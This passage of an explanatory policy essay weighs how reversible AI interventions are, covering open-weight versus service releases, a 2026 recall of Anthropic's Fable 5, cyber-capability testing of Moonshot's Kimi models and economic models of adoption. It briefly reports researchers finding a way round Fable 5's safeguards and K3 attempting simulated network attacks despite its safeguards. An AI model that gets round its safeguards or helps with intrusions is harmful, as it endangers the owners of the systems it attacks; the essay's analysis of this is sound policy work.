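Some people worry more that a weak law will come first and stay. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could forestall stronger regulation. The 1996 shield shows how that might happen. Companies would adapt to the weak law, and members of Congress could say they had already dealt with AI.

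Events since June don't settle this. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that the July FRONTIER Act was meant to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules. By December there were stronger bills that left the states free to go further, so weak proposals didn't prevent stronger ones. But Congress hadn't passed any of them, and a proposal, unlike a law in force, has no auditors, agency or compliance departments to defend it.

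If Congress passes the SAFE AI Act, the law may be most at risk of being changed or postponed in the period just afterwards. The power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. In Europe and Colorado, legislators made nearly all their changes during similar waiting periods. A shorter delay would give companies less time to get the law postponed, but also less time to prepare.

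## Can a released model be taken back, and how does release compare with pausing and regulating?

Nobody can revoke a published model the way President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order, with a signature. On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. After an *open-weight release* like this one, anyone with enough computing power can copy the weights, run the model and train it further without asking Moonshot. In a *service release*, the developer keeps control of the weights and people use the model through an app or over the internet.

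*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) notes that nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Moonshot could delete its own files and ask hosting sites to do the same, which would stop some casual users. The weights of its previous model, Kimi K3, take up 1.4 terabytes according to Forkast, so few people can run such a model at home. But copies would survive, and nobody could count them. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that K3 also came with a restrictive licence, which may deter companies that fear a lawsuit but won't stop criminals.

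Moonshot offered both models as a service before it published the weights, so for a short time it could still have withheld them. K3 went online on 16 July 2026, with the weights due by 27 July. In between, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI examined it for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average. The best earlier open-weight model had reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot still published the weights on schedule. The eleven-day gap gave it a chance to reconsider, but that chance was of little use because the company had already announced the release.

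For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot took a precaution earlier, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin reports the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. The published model succeeded on 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for K3.

It isn't clear how well the cut will last. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training, so the cut could limit what the model learned in that training, but not what K3 already knew. People who download the weights can also add hacking material back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) found that small models trained from the start without text about biological threats resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text. That result is more encouraging for developers who filter from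 the beginning than for those who start later.

### What a recall brings back

Anthropic has tried releasing a model in stages. In April 2026 it decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of the model's large increase in capabilities. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software. Willison, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, quotes the company's plan to develop safeguards before offering models of this class widely, and calls the extra time for trusted teams a reasonable trade-off.

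The wider release came on 9 June with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that questions on some risky topics go to a weaker model instead, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic also released the same underlying model to a small group of Glasswing partners as Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The order arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that repeatedly sent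 the model a greeting, and it stopped getting answers at 9:59 that evening, which suggests that a company can withdraw a service worldwide in under five hours.

The withdrawal lasted 19 days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Customers regained access to Fable 5, but it no longer behaved exactly as it had in June.

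The recall also couldn't undo what people had done with the model in those three days. They kept the programs it had written and anything they had learned from it about weaknesses in other people's software. Anyone who had saved enough of its answers could have used them to train another model. If somebody had used Fable 5 to break into a hospital's network, switching off the model wouldn't have removed the intruder.

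The customers also had no say. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a development project that stopped when the model became unavailable. Anthropic objected that one narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, but it obeyed. Users could only wait, while the government could undo the release and later its own order.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from its ChatGPT app. Many users protested, including some who had come to treat GPT-4o as a companion. GPT-5 did better on most tests, but for these users it was not a substitute. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, then removed it from the app again in February 2026. A company that expects such protests may hesitate to withdraw a model even when it has a good reason, much as officials hesitate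 to tear down a road they have just built.

### How much does one more open model add?

People who defend open-weight releases often reply that the dangerous abilities are already available elsewhere. Their argument concerns *marginal risk*, the extra harm a release makes possible beyond what people could do without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) propose assessing this risk by comparing the model with existing tools such as web search, taking existing defences into account, and then asking what the model adds. They found that most research on misuse hadn't made the comparison carefully enough to determine the marginal risk.

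How much K3.1 Pro adds to the hacking ability already available in open models depends on the baseline. By Moonshot's count, it solved 81% of the hacking tasks, while a rival open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved 85.7%, so it adds nothing over that model on this test. The version without the cuts would have been almost five points ahead of DeepSeek's model. But K3.1 Pro is almost 48 points ahead of K3, which Moonshot had published only three months earlier.

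A rule that compares each release only with the best open model already published could therefore allow a large increase in small steps. If every release may score up to five points above the previous best, ten releases can add 50 points, and each developer could truthfully say that its own release made little difference.

The test should also cover what people could turn a model into. Before publishing open-weight models in August 2025, OpenAI trained copies of the larger one to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. The copies fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI was already selling. That comparison is now out of date, but the method is sound. Moonshot's published figures for K3.1 Pro don't include anything similar.

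Anthropic used the marginal-risk argument to defend a service release. It found that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 took the model away from its users but left attackers with the ability that had worried the government.

Leading open-weight models trail closed ones by months, which limits what any developer can achieve by withdrawing a service. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's overall score to when the open model's weights were released. The gap was 64 days for K3.1 Pro and 175 days for Amazon's open model Ergo. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a typical gap of about four months. The gap is longer for hacking, where Barry's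 *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open model six to seven months behind closed ones.

On those figures, a company that withdraws its best model soon after launch can keep the model's hacking ability scarce for about half a year. After that, the company can still switch off the model, but people who want the ability can download a similar model.

### What withholding a model closes off

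A developer can usually publish private weights later, but it can't take back weights it has published. This looks like the asymmetry that justified leaving a plot of the Roman town undug. But as with the marsh, waiting causes losses, often for people who didn't make the decision.

Withholding a model's weights limits what outside researchers can do. With the weights, they can look at what happens inside the model, retrain it to see what changes, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same system. If they study a model through a service, the developer may alter or remove it before anyone can check their results. Open weights don't give researchers everything, though. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data.

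Other people need a model that nobody can take away. Mozilla's examples include a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them. In East Africa, farmers diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. Mozilla remarks that they didn't ask anyone's permission and couldn't have rented such tools. Fable 5's foreign users learned in June what it means to rent. A company in Nairobi that relied on the model lost it because of a dispute between an American company and the American government, which couldn't have happened with an open model it had already downloaded. (Anthropic also required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, so that it could investigate attacks. Someone running an open model on their own computers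 needn't show anyone their data.)

Governments seem to find these arguments hard to dismiss. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban could have covered only future releases.

Finally, a private model can be lost. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Storing a few terabytes costs very little compared with training a model, and it keeps open the option of running the model again. Future researchers might want to study old models, and some people think the models might have interests worth protecting. But only Anthropic can use that option, and the promise ends with the company. Preserved weights help someone who misses a retired model only if the company decides to run it again. Open weights make a more reliable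 archive because thousands of people can hold copies.

### Learning before use or through use

The case for holding back is that people will learn something in the meantime, but economists disagree about how. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, such as schools or banks. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but might be capable of causing a disaster. If a disaster happens, some sectors that switched can't switch back, and the damage they suffer grows with the technology's power.

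A sector should switch once

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_O and Q_N are the quality of the old and new technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The left side is therefore the sector's immediate gain from switching. On the right, μ is the probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which disaster would then strike, and η is the chance that the sector would be stuck. The bracket is the value of everything a stuck sector would lose, which depends on the damage δ, the discount rate ρ and the growth rates g_O and g_N.

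The crucial assumption is that μ falls as time passes without a disaster, no matter how few sectors have switched. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, μ starts at 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. The example also assumes that the old technology improves by 2% a year, the discount rate is 4%, half the sectors would be stuck, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. The new technology should take about 40 years to spread to every sector if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

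It seems odd that people should adopt a better technology more slowly. The explanation is in the last denominator. When damage grows at 2.6% a year and people discount it at 4%, damage that starts at 1 a year is worth about 71 today. When it grows at 3.8%, it is worth 500. Delay also costs less, because most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future. Working through the formula, the first sectors should actually adopt the faster technology sooner, after about nine years rather than eighteen, but by year 30 it should have reached only 14% of sectors, compared with 29% for the slower one. (If the damage in a sector is smaller than what the new technology produces there, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner.)

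Companies left to themselves would go faster than this because other people would bear part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the technology's use or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the crucial assumption. In this model, people find out whether AI is harmful only by using it, and wider use makes them more likely to notice. The model has two periods. In the example here, which ignores discounting, universal use brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if the AI is harmful, also does damage of 4 per period. The table shows the best level of use in the first period. The last column covers the case where laboratory tests always reveal the harm by the end of that period.

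| Chance that AI is harmful | Can people stop using it later? | If they learn only through use | If they learn from tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | No | 67% | None |
| 27% | Yes | 100% | None |
| 27% | No | 45% | None |

(The figures come from maximising Gans's expected value directly, because the manuscript's formula for partial use contains a slip in the algebra.)

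If there is a 27% chance that AI is harmful, using it for one period loses 0.08 on average, so people who couldn't learn anything from using it wouldn't use it. But if they can stop later, it is worth using AI everywhere for one period to learn whether it is harmful. There is a 73% chance that it isn't, in which case they gain 1 in the next period, so the experiment is worth 0.73 − 0.08 = 0.65 overall. If they can't stop, a smaller experiment is better, because they will have to keep whatever they have adopted.

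Gans agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that irreversibility is a reason for optimists to slow down. They differ because people learn by waiting in only one of the two models. Likewise, in the marsh example, waiting was pointless if the council could learn what the marsh did only by draining part of it.

Both assumptions hold for some harms. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, but thinks they can miss what happens when millions of people change their behaviour. In schools, for example, researchers can check in a week whether a model gives correct answers, but can't learn in a laboratory how ten years of homework help affects children. Acemoglu and Lensman also mention schools as a place where it might be impossible to remove AI even after it proved harmful. They accept that early use might help people learn, and leave that for later research. In a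 separate commentary, Gans (2024) recommends making AI adoption easier to reverse, which would move people to the rows in the table where experimenting is an acceptable risk.

A service release is close to those rows, while an open-weight release is close to the ones marked "No". The two also differ in a way that neither model covers. Anthropic could give Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations and watch what happened, but a developer can't test an open-weight release by publishing 45% of the weights. A developer that wants to learn gradually through use therefore has to start with a service.

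Anthropic spent thousands of hours with outside testers before launching Fable 5, but the government still heard about a new bypass within three days of the launch. That suggests testing before release misses things. However, researchers found the bypass by looking for one, and Anthropic thinks it did no harm, so this was more like extra laboratory work than learning from an accident.

### Five interventions side by side

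We can compare releases with pauses and laws by filling in the five blanks in the definition of reversibility. Each row of the table covers what it would take to undo an intervention if people came to regret it.

| Intervention | What has to come back | Who can bring it back | Time | Cost | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pause | The company's frontier training | The company | Days or weeks | Idle chips and lost work | Its training on the day it stopped |
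| International ban | Permission to train | As many governments as the treaty requires | Months to decades | Negotiations, then rebuilding teams | The rules before the ban |
| Law with a sunset clause | Freedom from the law's duties | Nobody has to act | Until the expiry date | Money already spent on compliance | The law before it passed |
| Service release | A world without public access to the model | The developer, or a government that can give it orders | Hours | Lost sales and disrupted users | Access on the day before release |
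| Open-weight release | A world without public access to the model | Nobody | Never, while copies survive | No sum would be enough | Access on the day before release |

A company that pauses training can start again without anyone else's consent. OpenAI took eleven days to restart in one case and several weeks in another, and some of its chips and staff had less to do in the meantime. It could resume the training, but it couldn't get back to where it would have been without the pause.

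Reversing an international ban on training large models would mean restoring everyone's permission to train them. The treaty's voting rule would determine how many governments had to agree, and the whaling moratorium suggests that this can take decades. Companies would then have to raise money and hire engineers again. The old rules could be restored in full even though chips and rivals had changed in the meantime.

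A law with a sunset clause expires on a known date without anyone having to act, unless legislators renew it. Companies never recover what they spent on complying, but they return to their earlier legal position.

Developers can end a service release in hours, as Anthropic did, and a government with authority over them can order them to. The developers lose sales and their customers lose work. Reversing an open-weight release would also mean returning to a world where the public couldn't use the model, so the feature and the baseline are the same in both cases. But no one could reverse an open-weight release, however much time or money they had.

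So releasing a model as a service leaves the developer more power to withdraw it than releasing its weights does, however one weighs time or money. A company is also freer to restart training after a voluntary pause than after an international ban or a law that forces it to stop. If the stoppages last equally long, the company has the same work to do afterwards, but under a ban or a law it needs other people's permission first.

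That settles three of the ten pairs, and only for those features. If a company cares more about its lead over its rivals than about its own training, the ban ranks above the pause, because the rivals have to stop too.

A sunset law and a ban are hard to rank even when they forbid the same thing. The law has a known end, which usually makes it easier to escape, but governments might lift a ban after one year while a deadlocked parliament left three years of the law to run. (A treaty could have its own expiry date, of course.)

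The remaining six pairs compare a release with some kind of restraint, which requires a judgment about what matters. Training can resume in weeks after a pause, but published weights can never be made private again. A pause therefore looks far more reversible than an open-weight release, though this compares recovering training with recovering secrecy, and people value secrecy differently. A security official may want it very much, while the Māori broadcaster doesn't want it at all and so loses nothing if the weights stay public for ever.

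### When two people rank the same pair differently

Even service and open-weight release become a disputed pair if people care about both the power to withdraw a model and whether a user can get it back after its developer has retired it. The following scores, from 0 to 10, are invented but fit the cases above.

| | Service release | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Ending public access to the model | 8 | 1 |
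| Getting the model back after the developer retires it | 3 | 9 |
| Total if ending access counts for 70% | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| Total if ending access counts for 30% | 4.5 | 6.6 |

For ending access, a service scores 8 rather than 10 because people keep what they have already made with the model. Open weights score 1 rather than 0 because hosting sites can make a model harder to find. For getting a model back, a service scores 3 because GPT-4o's users got it back for a while but had to ask. Open weights score 9 rather than 10 because users still need the hardware.

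The security official might assign 70% of the importance to ending access and would then prefer the service. The broadcaster might assign it 30% and would then prefer open weights. The ranking switches from open weights to the service when that share rises above about 46%. Neither of them is mistaken about how reversible the releases are.

They might agree more often if they talked about particular models. Hardly anyone will ever need to withdraw a te reo Māori speech model, so even the official could consider the ability to end access to it fairly unimportant. The broadcaster might consider that ability very important for a model that can break into well-defended networks. A single policy on open weights for all models would be wrong for one of these two.

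The scores also change with time. Once other developers have published equally capable models, withdrawing a service no longer takes the dangerous ability away from anyone. If the service's score for ending access therefore drops from 8 to 2, its total under the official's priorities falls from 6.5 to 2.3, and open weights score higher even for the official. A developer could offer a powerful model as a service first, then publish the weights after open models elsewhere had overtaken it. Users would still gain independence and researchers would still get an archive, but about a year later than if the weights had been published at the start.

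Not every developer can justify a release by pointing to models that are already out, because somebody has to publish first, and that first release is the one nobody can reverse.
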